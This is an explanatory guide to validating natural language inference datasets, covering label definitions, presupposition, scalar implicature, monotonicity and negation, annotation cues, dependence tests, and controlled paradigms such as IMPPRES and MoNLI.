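# How to check whether a natural language inference dataset tests the phenomenon it names

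## What an NLI dataset is and what it means for it to test a phenomenon

Natural language inference (NLI) is the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. The sentence being judged is the hypothesis, and the other is the premise. An NLI dataset is a collection of such pairs, or items, each with a label recording the right answer: entailment, contradiction or neutral. Some datasets use only two labels, entailed and not entailed. Researchers use NLI datasets to train language models and to test what trained models can do. An older name for the task is recognizing textual entailment (RTE), and many papers use the two names interchangeably.

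A much-used example is the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI), which Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015), in *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*, built out of photo captions. They showed online workers a caption without its photo and asked for three new captions, one per label. The instructions gave these examples for the caption "Two dogs are running through a field":

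- Entailment: "There are animals outdoors."
- Neutral: "Some puppies are running to catch a stick."
- Contradiction: "The pets are sitting on a couch."

The caption leaves open whether the dogs are puppies chasing a stick, but they can't be running and sitting at the same time.

Many other datasets test more narrowly whether a model can handle one named kind of inference, the phenomenon. Whether the published score measures that ability depends on what the labels mean, where the items came from, and what else a model could be doing when it gets them right or wrong.

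### What counts as following

The generally used definition of entailment comes from the RTE challenges, a series of competitions that began in 2004. Under the guidelines for a later round, NIST's *7th TEXTUAL ENTAILMENT CHALLENGE @ TAC 2011* (2011), a text entails a hypothesis if people who read the text would typically conclude that the hypothesis is "most likely true". Readers may draw on ordinary background knowledge.

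Logic has a stricter standard, under which A entails B only if B is true in every possible situation in which A is true, so "most likely" is not enough. *A Survey on Recognizing Textual Entailment as an NLP Evaluation* (Poliak, 2020) compares the two notions, and one of its examples from the first RTE challenge shows the difference. The premise reports that Kessler's team conducted 60,643 interviews with adults in 14 countries. The hypothesis is that the team interviewed more than 60,000 adults, and the label is "entailed". Most readers would agree with that label, but the entailment isn't strictly logical because the team could have interviewed some people twice.

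*Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) describes the usual NLI notion as semantic entailment, which means that, given the ordinary meanings of the words, the conclusion holds in every possible situation where the premise is true. "Tom is thin" then entails "Tom is not overweight", although the logical form of the sentences doesn't guarantee it. The same paper calls letting readers settle the label "entailment by democracy". It argues that this is reasonable for studying how people use language but provides no standard for whether an inference is correct.

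In *Reverse-engineering NLI*, Blanck, Noble and Chatzikyriakidis (2026) tried to work out which notion of inference the SNLI labels follow. It can't be the "if a then b" of propositional logic, because for any two sentences at least one of "if a then b" and "if a then not b" is true, so no pair could be neutral. They therefore compared two readings that range over possible situations. On the strict reading, a entails b when b holds in every possible situation where a holds, written □(a → b), and a contradicts b when □(a → ¬b). The other reading adds that a must be possible, ◇a, which suits a dataset whose premises are captions of real photos. Without this condition, an impossible premise would both entail and contradict everything.

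On the strict reading, swapping the premise and hypothesis of a contradiction always gives another contradiction, whereas the reading with ◇a guarantees only that the swapped pair is not an entailment. Blanck and colleagues trained a model on SNLI plus some machine-written items, then tested it on swapped contradictions. The model labelled 79.5% of them contradictions and only 0.4% entailments. They take this result, together with a series of similar tests, as favouring the reading with ◇a.

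The evidence is weaker than those percentages suggest. "Not an entailment" is an easier prediction to satisfy than "a contradiction". Also, of 50 swapped pairs examined that the model had called neutral, 25 had a wording problem, with "the man" in the new premise and "a man" in the new hypothesis. Still, eleven years after SNLI appeared, finding out what its labels mean takes an experiment. The maker of a new dataset can prevent this by writing down what each label means.

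Even a written definition leaves open whether the two sentences describe the same event. Bowman and colleagues pair "A boat sank in the Pacific Ocean" with the same sentence about the Atlantic. The pair is a contradiction if both sentences are about one boat, but neutral if they are about two. Always assuming a single event has absurd results, because a sentence about a Supreme Court appointment would then contradict one about somebody's lunch. Bowman and colleagues instead tied both sentences to one photo, which they say reduces the problem without removing it.

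### Three phenomena

A presupposition is something a speaker takes for granted. For example, "Jo's cat yawned" presupposes "Jo has a cat". Unlike an ordinary entailment, a presupposition remains when the sentence is negated or turned into a question, so "Jo's cat didn't yawn" also presupposes that Jo has a cat.

A scalar implicature arises when a speaker picks a weaker word where a stronger one was available. "Jo ate some of the cake" suggests "Jo didn't eat all of the cake", because a speaker who knew Jo had finished it would normally have said "all". The speaker can take the suggestion back ("In fact, Jo ate all of it") without contradicting herself. The cake and cat examples both come from *Are Natural Language Inference Models IMPPRESsive?* by Jeretič, Warstadt and colleagues (2020), who built the IMPPRES dataset to test these two phenomena.

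Monotonicity concerns swaps between specific and general words. "Ada bought a MacBook" entails "Ada bought a laptop", but not the reverse. Adding "not" reverses the direction, so "Ada did not buy a laptop" entails "Ada did not buy a MacBook". (The words are adapted from an example in Chen (2021), *Attentive Tree-structured Network for Monotonicity Reasoning*.) Linguists call the plain context upward and the negated one downward.

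For scalar implicature, the correct label depends on whether entailment is defined logically or pragmatically. Going from "some" to "not all" is neutral in logic, but it is an entailment if "some" is read as "some but not all". Going from "all" to "some" is an entailment in logic, but a contradiction on that same reading. Jeretič and colleagues store both a logical and a pragmatic label for each of these pairs. With only one of the labels, a dataset would count a model's answers as wrong even if the model consistently followed the other definition.

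### Where the items come from

Linguists used to write items by hand. FraCaS, a test suite from the mid-1990s, has 346 such problems, grouped by semantic phenomenon. Newer datasets mostly draw on four other sources.

About 2,500 crowd workers built SNLI by writing hypotheses for labels they were given, which yielded 570,152 pairs. The method is fast and the language is natural, but people asked to write false captions fall into habits that leave traces in the wording. These traces, called annotation artifacts, appear in both SNLI and its successor MultiNLI, which covers several genres of speech and writing. The method also doesn't control which phenomena appear. When Jeretič and colleagues had three experts read 200 random pairs from MultiNLI, at least two of the experts agreed on a presupposition in only 8 pairs and on an implicature in only 3. A high score on MultiNLI is therefore almost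 no evidence that a model handles either.

**Templates** solve that problem by generating pairs automatically. The maker fixes a sentence pattern, a program fills the slots from a word list, and the label follows from the pattern. IMPPRES has over 25,000 such pairs, built from a vocabulary of more than 3,000 items. Some of the sentences are very odd, such as "Sabrina only reveals this pasta". The pairs also contain simple regularities that a model could learn if it trained on them, so Jeretič and colleagues meant the set for testing only. *Probing Natural Language Inference Models through Semantic Fragments* (2019) used a similar method for monotonicity and other logical phenomena, but also tested whether models could learn the patterns from scratch.

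**Corpus sentences** are sentences written for another purpose. The RTE organisers took premises from natural text and wrote hypotheses for them. A related method, recasting, turns data annotated for another task into premise and hypothesis pairs. One recast collection has over half a million pairs from 13 older datasets and covers seven phenomena. Poliak, who worked on that collection, warns that recasting can introduce irrelevant clues. In one recast paraphrase set, a replacement word could count as wrong just because it was a different part of speech, which has little to do with understanding paraphrase.

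**Language models** now write many dataset items. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) found model-generated items in 31.2% of the 445 benchmarks it reviewed. Blanck and colleagues gave three open models a prompt close to the original SNLI instructions, with worked examples, and got usable items. They checked 100 generated or derived items by hand and disagreed with the expected label on 9. A more worrying problem was that the label could often be predicted from the hypothesis alone. On human-written SNLI items, a model that saw both sentences beat one that saw only the hypothesis by 15 points. On items from Llama 3.3, the larger of two Llama models they tried, the gap was 2.1 points. Giving models the crowd workers' task seems to reproduce the workers' habits, with less variety.

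### From the phenomenon to the claim

Whether a dataset tests the phenomenon it names is a question of construct validity, which Bean and colleagues define as the degree to which a benchmark score provides evidence for claims about the phenomenon the benchmark is meant to measure. The idea comes from psychological testing, where researchers can't observe a trait like extraversion directly and have to measure it indirectly, with a questionnaire.

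An NLI test links a phenomenon to a set of items, the items to a score, and the score to a claim about the model. Suppose a dataset is meant to test presupposition. The phenomenon is that certain assumptions survive negation, questions and the like. The items are pairs such as "Jo's cat didn't yawn" and "Jo has a cat". The score is the share of items a model labels correctly, and the claim is that the model understands presupposition. Any of these links can fail. The items might cover only possessives. The score might combine the negated sentences with plain ones, where ordinary entailment gives the same answer. Or the claim might be about presupposition in general when every item was about pets.

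Psychologists also test the chain by comparing scores across tests. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) restates their two criteria, which go back to Cronbach and Meehl in 1955. Measures of the same thing should correlate (convergent validity), and they should correlate more with each other than with measures of something else (discriminant validity). If scores on two mathematics benchmarks correlate no better with each other than with scores on a geography quiz, it is hard to maintain that they measure mathematics. Likewise, two presupposition datasets should rank models similarly, and more similarly than a presupposition dataset and a monotonicity dataset do. This comparison requires several datasets and a good number of models, so someone about to publish a single new dataset will have to look mainly at the items.

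### Right answers without the inference

A model can get an item right without making the inference the item was written to test. It may instead rely on a cue, which is a feature that predicts the label without that inference. Schlegel, Nenadic and Batista-Navarro (2022), in *A survey of methods for revealing and overcoming weaknesses*, give the word "no" as an example. In SNLI and MultiNLI, "no" occurs more often with contradiction than with entailment, so guessing "contradiction" whenever it appears is often right. But the guess is wrong when the premise is "No cats are in the room" and the hypothesis is "No cats are under the bed", because the premise entails the hypothesis. A randomly held-out test set doesn't expose the problem, since it has the same skew. A model can also answer from memory. *NLI under the Microscope* (2025) notes that prompted models may have seen SNLI in their web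 training data.

Monotonicity is the clearest example. In *Can neural networks understand monotonicity reasoning?* (2019), Yanaka, Mineshima and colleagues built a test set with both upward and downward items. The leading models at the time scored under 55% and did worst on the downward items. According to *Supporting Context Monotonicity Abstractions in Neural NLI Models* (2021), models trained on datasets like MultiNLI tended to treat every context as upward, so they consistently gave the opposite label on downward items. These models would have scored very well on a test with only upward items, despite lacking the skill it was meant to test.

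### Wrong answers for unrelated reasons

The opposite failure gets less attention. *Can recursive neural tensor networks learn logical reasoning?* (2013) pointed out early on that a model might have mastered monotonicity and still mislabel the test items because of an ambiguous word, an ambiguous sentence structure, a pronoun, or an unstated suggestion that the label doesn't reflect. The paper avoided this by restricting the language to sentences with one strictly literal reading, which works but makes the test less like ordinary English.

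Models that answer from a written prompt can fail in more ways. Bean and colleagues list rigid answer formats, complicated instructions and missing world knowledge. A model that correctly infers that Jo has a cat gets no credit if it replies with a sentence and the scoring program accepts only a single letter. Unfamiliar phrasing can also lower scores. Schlegel and colleagues point out that sets built to test one phenomenon usually look unlike the data a model trained on, so a low score mixes weakness at the phenomenon with trouble handling the change of style. They know of no formal way to separate the two.

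Cues raise a score and unrelated difficulties lower it. A dataset can contain both, so a believable, middling score doesn't show that either is absent.

### How many datasets had been checked

*Beyond Leaderboards* (2020), the first version of the survey by Schlegel, Nenadic and Batista-Navarro, covered 69 papers on weaknesses in datasets and models. It also examined 75 datasets to see whether anyone had tested them for cues or filtered out items that were easy for an existing model. There was no information for 36 of them.

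The 2022 journal version covers more papers (121) and reports that 46 of 96 datasets were unchecked. Its numbers are slightly inconsistent, since the methods section gives a total of 95 datasets and the appendix lists 45 unchecked ones. With any of these numbers, the unchecked share is 47% or 48%, compared with 48% in the first version.

The figure includes more than datasets of premise and hypothesis pairs, because the 2020 version uses "NLI" broadly and counts reading-comprehension datasets, where a model answers questions about a passage. A dataset that nobody has checked may still be sound. The survey's search for papers ended in October 2020, before most datasets written with the help of language models existed.

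## Defining the phenomenon and checking that it decides the label

Two people could build quite different datasets from a name like "presupposition", because it leaves most decisions open, such as whether "Jo's cat" or "Jo stopped smoking" counts. The maker therefore first needs an operational definition, a written rule that someone else could use to work out which items belong and what label each should have. The next step is to check whether the phenomenon decides the labels of the items that contain it, since in several well-known datasets it often doesn't.

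### Writing the definition

It usually helps to define the phenomenon more narrowly than its name suggests. *CRAwLeR* (Jalocha and Michelsen, 2026), for example, tests whether a document search system uses the context around a passage. That could mean many things, so the paper limits it to legal passages that refer to another passage (say, "paragraph 4(1)") and can't be matched to a query without it. A program can find such references, and a reader can check whether a query needs the other passage. When Jalocha and Michelsen examined a random sample, about 80% of the queries pointed to the right passage and required the context.

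A similarly narrow definition for one kind of presupposition might read:

- Scope: the inference from a possessive ("Jo's cat") to the existence of the thing possessed ("Jo has a cat").
- Exclusions: possessives that don't express having ("Jo's train was late"), and premises that state the conclusion outright somewhere else.
- Subtypes: the possessive in a plain sentence, in a negated one, in a question, after "it's possible that", and after "if".
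- Label pattern: in all five subtypes, "Jo has a cat" is an entailment, "Jo doesn't have a cat" a contradiction, and "Amy has a cat" neutral.

The subtypes and the label pattern follow the IMPPRES dataset. The pattern is the most useful part because it separates presuppositions from ordinary entailments and scalar implicatures. "Jo's cat yawned" also entails "A cat yawned", but like other ordinary entailments, this one disappears in the other four subtypes. Scalar implicatures also disappear in questions.

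Writing out the pattern also exposes gaps in the definition of the labels. A question is neither true nor false, so "true in every situation where the premise is true" can't be applied when the premise is "Did Jo's cat yawn?". The guidelines need an extra rule, for instance that whatever the speaker takes for granted counts as entailed. This rule matters for statements too, because the presupposed fact is usually new to the reader. In an example from Jeretič and colleagues, a listener who hears that the King of Sweden wears glasses learns that Sweden has a king.

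For negation, the definition has to cover scope, the part of the sentence that the negation applies to. *ScoNe* (She, Bowman and colleagues, 2023) starts from a pair in which the premise says the cowboy fell off a horse and the hypothesis replaces "horse" with "racehorse". That pair is neutral, and negating the fall in both sentences makes it an entailment. With "The cowboy did not fear anything, until he fell off a horse", the pair stays neutral because "not" applies to the fearing. Two negations that both apply to the fall cancel out. The label therefore changes only when exactly one negation applies to the swapped word, and this rule predicts the label for each of the dataset's six conditions.

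### Counting trigger words

The easiest way to find a phenomenon in existing data is to search for words that go with it, but the resulting count can overstate how many pairs test the phenomenon. The MultiNLI paper reports that 22% of the dataset's development pairs contain words such as "regret" or "stopped", which trigger presuppositions. When three experts read 200 pairs for Jeretič and colleagues, at least two of them agreed on a presupposition in only 8.

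A presupposition trigger such as "stopped" can appear in a sentence without affecting the label. The premise "Ann stopped smoking in May" presupposes that Ann used to smoke, but the label for the hypothesis "Ann quit in the spring" depends on knowing that "stopped" means "quit" and that May is in spring.

The experts had a combined 17 years of training in formal semantics and pragmatics. For each pair, they noted whether a presupposition or implicature connected the sentences, which subtype it was, and whether the trigger was under negation or something similar. At least one expert found a connection in 42% of the pairs. On closer inspection, the tag didn't fit the inference in 14 of these pairs, and in another 27 the inference was present but didn't affect the label. That left 23 presuppositions and 19 implicatures, or 21% of the sample.

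The 21% is close to the 22% from the trigger count only by coincidence. Most of the remaining cases were assumptions that something exists or loose guesses from world knowledge, and few involved a particular trigger word. Only one of the pairs the experts agreed on illustrated an inference that IMPPRES tests.

Jeretič and colleagues take the low agreement as a sign that MultiNLI has few clear cases. It could also mean that the experts defined "presupposition" and "implicature" differently. In either case, counting triggers doesn't replace reading the items.

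### Negations that make no difference

Negation should be easier, since "not" is easy to spot and usually reverses the meaning. In *An Analysis of Natural Language Inference Benchmarks through the Lens of Negation*, Hossain, Kovatchev and colleagues (2020) first measured how common it is. Between 23% and 30% of sentences in online reviews, conversations and books contain a negation, compared with 9% in Wikipedia. MultiNLI is near the bottom of the 23–30% range, but SNLI has almost no negation because its sentences describe what is in photos.

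They then read 100 pairs with a negation from each of three benchmarks, and called a negation important if removing it would change the label. The negation in "A man with no shirt on is performing with a baton" is unimportant for the hypothesis "A man is doing things with a baton", because the hypothesis is true whether or not he is wearing a shirt.

| Benchmark | Sentences with a negation | Unimportant negations, existing pairs | Unimportant negations, purpose-built pairs |
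|---|---|---|---|
| RTE | 7.2% | 76% | 56% |
| SNLI | 1.2% | 48% | 42% |
| MultiNLI | 22.6% | 52% | 43% |

With 100 pairs per benchmark, these percentages have a sampling error of up to about 10 points either way. Even so, a reader who skipped every "not" would still reach the right label on roughly half of the SNLI and MultiNLI pairs and on most of the RTE pairs.

The last column covers Hossain and colleagues' attempt to build a better test of negation. They took 1,500 existing pairs, added "not" to the main verb of the premise, the hypothesis or both, and relabelled the resulting 4,500 pairs by hand. The share of unimportant negations fell, but by less than one might expect from a set built to test negation. Inserting a phenomenon into a pair doesn't ensure that it affects the label. For example, one premise became "Dr. Pridi was not forced into exile, and Field Marshal Pibul again assumed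 power", which entails that Pibul was a field marshal with or without the "not".

The results also depend heavily on the label. In existing SNLI pairs, 24% of the negations in contradictions were unimportant, compared with 93% in neutral pairs. Many neutral hypotheses mention something the premise doesn't address, so the pair stays neutral however the negation is edited. To test negation, neutral items have to be neutral because of how the negation works, like the horse and racehorse pairs.

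This affects what a score on "the items with negation" means. RoBERTa, a leading model in 2020, scored 91.6% on SNLI's development pairs overall and 91.7% on those with a negation, but only 51.9% on the new SNLI pairs, where always guessing the most common label would score 56.5%. The 91.7% therefore did not show that RoBERTa had mastered negation. Much stronger models exist now, but selecting items because they contain a particular word would be just as misleading for them.

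A follow-up paper, *An Analysis of Negation in Natural Language Understanding Corpora* (Hossain, Chinnappa and Blanco, 2022), covered eight datasets for six language tasks. In one of them, QNLI, the task is to decide whether a sentence answers a question, and 97.7% of the negations were unimportant. RoBERTa's F1 score (a measure of accuracy that allows for uneven labels) was 0.92 on the items with unimportant negations and 0.67 on those with important ones. The researchers read 852 QNLI items with negation, so the second score is a rough estimate based on about 20 items.

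### A dependence test

The check that Hossain and colleagues used for negation can be extended to other phenomena, provided that the maker has written down a label pattern:

1. For each item, choose an edit that removes the phenomenon, and record the label that the definition predicts afterwards.
2. Make the edit, changing as little else as possible.
3. Give the edited item to someone who has seen neither the original label nor the prediction, and ask for a label.
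4. Compute the share of items whose new label matches the prediction.

People don't label perfectly consistently, so some labels will change for no good reason. Mixing in unedited items gives an idea of how many.

For some phenomena, an edit is predicted to leave the label unchanged. Presupposition under negation is the standard case, since "Jo has a cat" follows from the premise with or without the "not". If the test only counted changed labels, a perfect set of such items would score zero. But an unchanged label isn't enough on its own, since the item about the shirtless man with the baton also keeps its label. The presupposition items need a second edit that removes the trigger, which should change the label to neutral.

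| Phenomenon | Premise → hypothesis (an entailment) | Edit | Predicted label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monotonicity under negation | "Ada did not buy a laptop" → "Ada did not buy a MacBook" | Remove "not" from both sentences | Neutral |
| Presupposition under negation | "Jo's cat didn't yawn" → "Jo has a cat" | Remove "not" | Entailment |
| Presupposition under negation | The same pair | Replace "Jo's cat" with "the cat" | Neutral |
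| Scalar implicature, pragmatic labels | "Jo ate some of the cake" → "Jo didn't eat all of the cake" | Write "some, and possibly all," | Neutral |

Suppose a dataset called "inference under negation" has 200 items, 120 testing monotonicity and 80 testing presupposition. The maker removes the negation from every item and has the results relabelled. Among the monotonicity items, 90 get the predicted new label, 6 get a different new label, and 24 keep their original label. Among the presupposition items, 72 keep their original label, as predicted, and 8 get a new one.

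Counting changes gives 90 + 6 + 8 = 104 items, or 52%. This makes the dataset look poor, mainly because presupposition items count as failures when their labels correctly stay the same. Counting matches with the prediction gives 90 + 72 = 162 items, or 81%, which is too high. So the maker applies the second edit to the 72 presupposition items that passed, and only 54 turn neutral. The other 18 have premises like "Jo owns a cat, and her cat didn't yawn", where the conclusion follows without any presupposition. The final figure is 90 + 54 = 144 items, or 72%.

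If the 200 items were a random sample from a larger dataset, the share for the whole dataset would probably be between 66% and 78%. For a set this small, it makes sense to read the 56 failures, then repair or drop them. The 6 monotonicity items that changed in an unexpected direction are worth checking especially carefully, because either the edit altered something else or the original label was wrong.

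The first edit also shows how well a model could do while ignoring negation. Removing "not" left the label unchanged in 24 + 72 = 96 items, so a model that ignored the word but was otherwise perfect would score 48%. On the presupposition items alone, it would score 90%. She and her colleagues report the same kind of baseline for ScoNe, where ignoring negation gives the right answer in four of the six conditions, for a score of 66%. If a dataset's maker publishes this baseline alongside it, readers can see that a model could reach a score like 66% without handling negation.

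The test works best for phenomena expressed in one or two words. Nobody can cleanly edit out world knowledge or the fact that two phrases refer to the same person. For those phenomena, and for large existing datasets, researchers have mostly relied on experts who read each item and tag what it requires.

### Coding existing data by hand

The most thorough attempt is *ANLIzing the Adversarial Natural Language Inference Dataset* (Williams, Thrush and Kiela, 2022). Adversarial NLI is a dataset whose crowd workers tried to write hypotheses that a particular model would get wrong. Williams and colleagues tagged its 3,200 development pairs with 40 types of inference, under headings such as numerical, reference and reasoning. A tag applied only if the annotator believed a person would need the phenomenon to arrive at the label. This rule resembles the dependence test without the editing. One expert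 with a decade of linguistic training tagged all the pairs, which took several hundred hours.

A second expert then retagged 300 of the pairs. The two agreed 72% of the time on the broad headings and 91% on the detailed tags. Williams and colleagues compare these figures with a chance level of 50%, but chance agreement is 50% only for a tag that applies to half the pairs. When a tag is rare, two annotators who apply it at random will still agree on most pairs, because both leave it off.

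The two experts agreed on the presupposition tag barely more often than chance would predict. One used it for 19 of the 300 pairs and the other for 66, and they agreed on 74.9% of pairs, against 74.5% expected by chance. The published figures imply that both chose the tag for only about 5 pairs. For negation, they used the tag 34 and 33 times and agreed on 94.3% of pairs, against about 80% expected by chance. With the same preparation, then, the experts could reliably identify when negation mattered but not when presupposition did. This is a reason for caution in reporting a model's score on "the presupposition items" in this dataset.

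Williams and colleagues also report F1 between the two experts, which ignores pairs that neither tagged. It averaged 0.44 across all tags and about 0.6 for the broad headings. They consider this level of agreement acceptable given the difficulty of the task, which seems fair for the broad headings.

Coding a reader's explanation may be easier than coding the sentences. *LiTEx* (2025) sorts the reasons people wrote for their labels, and its annotators agreed closely on most categories, with an F1 of 0.97 for pragmatic inference. This is probably because an explanation shows which inference the reader made, whereas an expert who sees only the sentence pair has to guess. But *Agree, Disagree, Explain* (2025) uses the same categories and finds that readers can differ in their reasons as well as their labels, so an item can test presupposition for one reader and something else for another.

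Two other well-known resources avoid coding finished items. *GLUE* (2018), a collection of language tasks, includes a diagnostic set of about 1,100 items. For this set, *GLUE* started from a list of phenomena, found real sentences that were easy to adapt to each one, and edited them into pairs. The set has four broad categories (word meaning, sentence structure, logic, and knowledge), each divided into finer ones. The often-quoted agreement of 0.73 (where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect) is for the entailment labels, so it is not evidence that the categories are reliable.

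Chen and Gao (2022), in *CURRICULUM*, assigned one existing dataset to each of 36 phenomena and converted them all to NLI format. They chose datasets that evaluate specific phenomena, but each "phenomenon" is then whatever the original dataset contains. One of the 36 is called HellaSwag, after its dataset. A score on it measures how well a model does on HellaSwag, and a researcher would need a separate argument to base a claim about common sense on that score.

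### Overlapping categories

The usual objection to these schemes is that their categories overlap and nobody agrees on what they are. *Survey of NLU Benchmarks Diagnosing Linguistic Phenomena* (AL Jallad, Ghneim and Rebdawi, 2025) confirms the disagreement. It found no shared names and no standard list of phenomena. One scheme it compares puts negation under syntax and another puts it under logic, while GLUE puts words like "unaffordable" under word meaning. The GLUE paper acknowledges that there is "certainly room to argue" about its categories.

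Overlap is just as common. The four broad categories in GLUE's diagnostic set have 1,440 entries in total for about 1,100 items. Joshi, Aditya and colleagues (2020), in *TaxiNLI*, tagged 10,071 MultiNLI pairs with an average of 1.6 categories each. *Investigating Reasons for Disagreement in Natural Language Inference* (2022), which classifies what makes readers choose different labels, tried to separate whether two sentences describe the same event from whether they mention the same people. It merged the two because deciding that two sentences about street vendors describe one event means assuming that the vendors are the same. The scheme was still hard to apply after the merge. When *Ecologically Valid Explanations for Label Variation in NLI* (2023) recoded items with it, agreement with the original codes was only 0.30, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance.

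Some of this overlap is harmless, because many inferences depend on two phenomena at once. One GLUE item has the premise "The timing of the meeting has not been considered" and the hypothesis that it "has not been set". GLUE tags it for both word meaning and downward monotonicity. Removing "not" from both sentences makes the pair neutral, and so does replacing "set" with an unrelated word like "mentioned". The label depends on both phenomena, so tagging the item for only one would be arbitrary.

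Comparing a model's scores across categories can mislead. A model that doesn't know how "set" and "considered" are related will lose a point for monotonicity as well as word meaning, even if it handles "not" perfectly. Categories also differ in how hard their items are. The GLUE paper therefore recommends comparing different models on the same category rather than one model across categories. A dataset maker who wants to claim that a model is worse at monotonicity than at word meaning needs items where only one of the two can cause an error.

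## Building controlled sets with minimal pairs and control items

Dataset makers can get such items by writing them in groups instead of one at a time. A minimal pair is two items that differ in one respect, chosen because it bears on the label. A paradigm (some papers say "contrast set") is a larger fixed group made from the same words, with items for every condition of the design. Its target items require the phenomenon, while its control items either rule out a shortcut or test a skill that the targets depend on. A diagnostic set is a collection of such groups for one phenomenon, usually meant only for testing.

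IMPPRES, which Jeretič and colleagues built for scalar implicature and presupposition, is worth examining in detail because its controls revealed some problems but not others.

### Twelve pairs for "some" and "all"

The implicature half of IMPPRES covers six kinds of scale (sets of words ordered by strength): "some" and "all", "or" and "and", "can" and "have to", numbers, adjectives such as "good" and "excellent", and verbs such as "run" and "sprint". For each kind, a program generated 100 paradigms of 12 pairs. In the table, "some" stands for a sentence like "Some skateboards tipped over", "not all" for "Not all skateboards tipped over", and so on.

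| Item | Premise | Hypothesis | Pragmatic label | Logical label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| target | some | not all | entailment | neutral |
| target | not all | some | entailment | neutral |
| target | some | all | contradiction | neutral |
| target | all | some | contradiction | entailment |
| target | not all | none | contradiction | neutral |
| target | none | not all | contradiction | entailment |
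| control | all | none | contradiction | contradiction |
| control | none | all | contradiction | contradiction |
| control | some | none | contradiction | contradiction |
| control | none | some | contradiction | contradiction |
| control | all | not all | contradiction | contradiction |
| control | not all | all | contradiction | contradiction |

The logical and pragmatic definitions give different labels for every target item, so each answer matches one definition or neither. They give the same label for each control item, so following one definition instead of the other can't explain a model's errors there.

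Rocchietti, Achena and colleagues (2022) wrote about 4,000 pairs by hand for *FANCY* and stored only one kind of label. One of the mistakes they list for the model RoBERTa has the premise "No arrow hit the target" and the hypothesis "Not all arrows hit the target". They labeled the pair contradiction, but RoBERTa answered entailment, which is the correct logical answer according to the "none" to "not all" row in the table.

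Jeretič and colleagues trained BERT, a language model from 2018, and two simpler models on MultiNLI, then tested all three. BERT got nearly all the controls right for all six kinds of scale. The simpler models' control scores varied so much that their answers on the targets are hard to interpret. On the "some" and "all" targets, BERT gave the pragmatic answer 55% of the time, the logical answer 36%, and an answer that fits neither definition 9%.

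Jeretič and colleagues call this strong evidence that BERT learned the implicature, but the evidence looks more mixed when the results are split by condition. BERT leaned towards the pragmatic answer, more so when "some" was in the premise than when it was in the hypothesis, and less so when the sentences contained a negation. A model that consistently applied either definition would score close to 100% on one set of labels.

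BERT did much worse on most of the other scales. It treated "or" and "and" as synonyms, and did the same with the adjectives and verbs, predicting that "good" entails "excellent" as well as the reverse. Its answers for "can" and "have to" were spread over all three labels. Its answers for numbers, which also have an "exactly" reading, didn't consistently fit any reading.

BERT had passed the controls for all of these scales. But a model could get every control right even if it took "some" to mean "all", and therefore "not all" to mean "none", because each control pairs a positive sentence with a negative one. On the targets, this model would match the logical label in two of the six rows ("all" to "some" and "none" to "not all") and neither label in the other four. Someone who looked only at the totals would conclude that it reasons logically 33% of the time.

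The controls therefore test negation but not the difference in strength between "some" and "all". Another control could test that difference by pairing the premise "Some, and possibly all, skateboards tipped over" with the hypothesis "All skateboards tipped over". The words "and possibly all" cancel the implicature, so the pair is neutral under both definitions, but a model that treats "some" and "all" as synonyms should label it entailment.

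### Nineteen pairs for a presupposition

The presupposition part covers eight kinds of trigger, again with 100 paradigms each, and each paradigm has 19 pairs. Besides possessives, the triggers include "only", "both" and change-of-state verbs ("The cat escaped" presupposes that the cat used to be captive). By these counts, IMPPRES contains 7,200 implicature pairs and 15,200 presupposition pairs, or 22,400 in total, although the paper reports 25,500.

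| Premise | "Jo has a cat" | "Jo doesn't have a cat" | "Amy has a cat" | Control: "Jo's cat yawned" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jo's cat yawned. | entailment | contradiction | neutral | – |
| Jo's cat didn't yawn. | entailment | contradiction | neutral | contradiction |
| It's possible that Jo's cat yawned. | entailment | contradiction | neutral | neutral |
| Did Jo's cat yawn? | entailment | contradiction | neutral | neutral |
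| If Jo's cat yawned, it's OK. | entailment | contradiction | neutral | neutral |

Suppose a model answers that "Did Jo's cat yawn?" entails "Jo has a cat". The label is right, but the model may have ignored the question form and read the premise as "Jo's cat yawned". Jeretič and colleagues therefore count the answer as evidence that the presupposition survives the question only if the model meets two conditions in the same paradigm:

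- It answers neutral for the control, from "Did Jo's cat yawn?" to "Jo's cat yawned". A model that ignores the question form fails this condition.
- It answers entailment from the plain sentence "Jo's cat yawned" to "Jo has a cat". If it doesn't, it hasn't connected the possessive with having a cat, and its right answer for the question was an accident.

The same conditions apply to negation, except that the right answer for the control is contradiction.

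BERT scored above chance on every control and 100% on negation. With plain sentences, it always recognised the presuppositions of possessives and "only", but almost never those about numbers. In the paradigms that met both conditions, it was right at least 80% of the time when the trigger was in a question, under negation or in another frame. A bag-of-words model, which ignores word order, scored at least 90%.

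The bag-of-words model's 90% is less impressive than it sounds because it covers only the paradigms that met both conditions. The model scored at or below chance on the controls, so no more than about a third of its paradigms can have qualified. Anyone who filters results this way should report how many paradigms remain. Jeretič and colleagues also point out a plausible reason for the model's success, which is that a trigger usually carries its presupposition wherever it appears in the sentence, so word order matters little.

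A more serious weakness is that no model reliably beat chance in the "Amy has a cat" column once the trigger was in a question, a negation or a similar frame. A model that accepts "Jo has a cat" but can't tell that nothing follows about Amy may be reacting to the shared words instead of the presupposition. Neither of the two conditions excludes this, because neither involves Amy. An easy third condition would be to require the right answer about Amy in the same paradigm.

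### Changing one word, then moving the negation

You can also make controlled groups without templates, by editing existing sentences. Geiger, Richardson and Potts (2020) did this with SNLI sentences to build the MoNLI dataset in *Neural Natural Language Inference Models Partially Embed Theories of Lexical Entailment*. They chose a noun in each sentence and looked it up in WordNet, a database that links words to more general and more specific ones. They then replaced the noun with a linked word if that word appeared in SNLI's training data and the new sentence made sense.

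Each swap produces two items that test monotonicity. "The three children are not holding plants" entails "The three children are not holding flowers", and the reverse is neutral. MoNLI has 2,678 items, 1,202 with the swapped word under negation and 1,476 without. Exactly half of the items are labeled entailment.

BERT trained on SNLI scored 94.4% on the items without negation and 2.2% on those with it. A model that ignored "not" would score about 6% on the negated items, so BERT seems to have ignored the word rather than guessed. Unfamiliar vocabulary can't explain the low score, because the sentences and the new words came from SNLI. Rocchietti and colleagues found the same split in their hand-written pairs, where RoBERTa mislabelled 189 of 222 downward items but only 25 of 138 upward ones.

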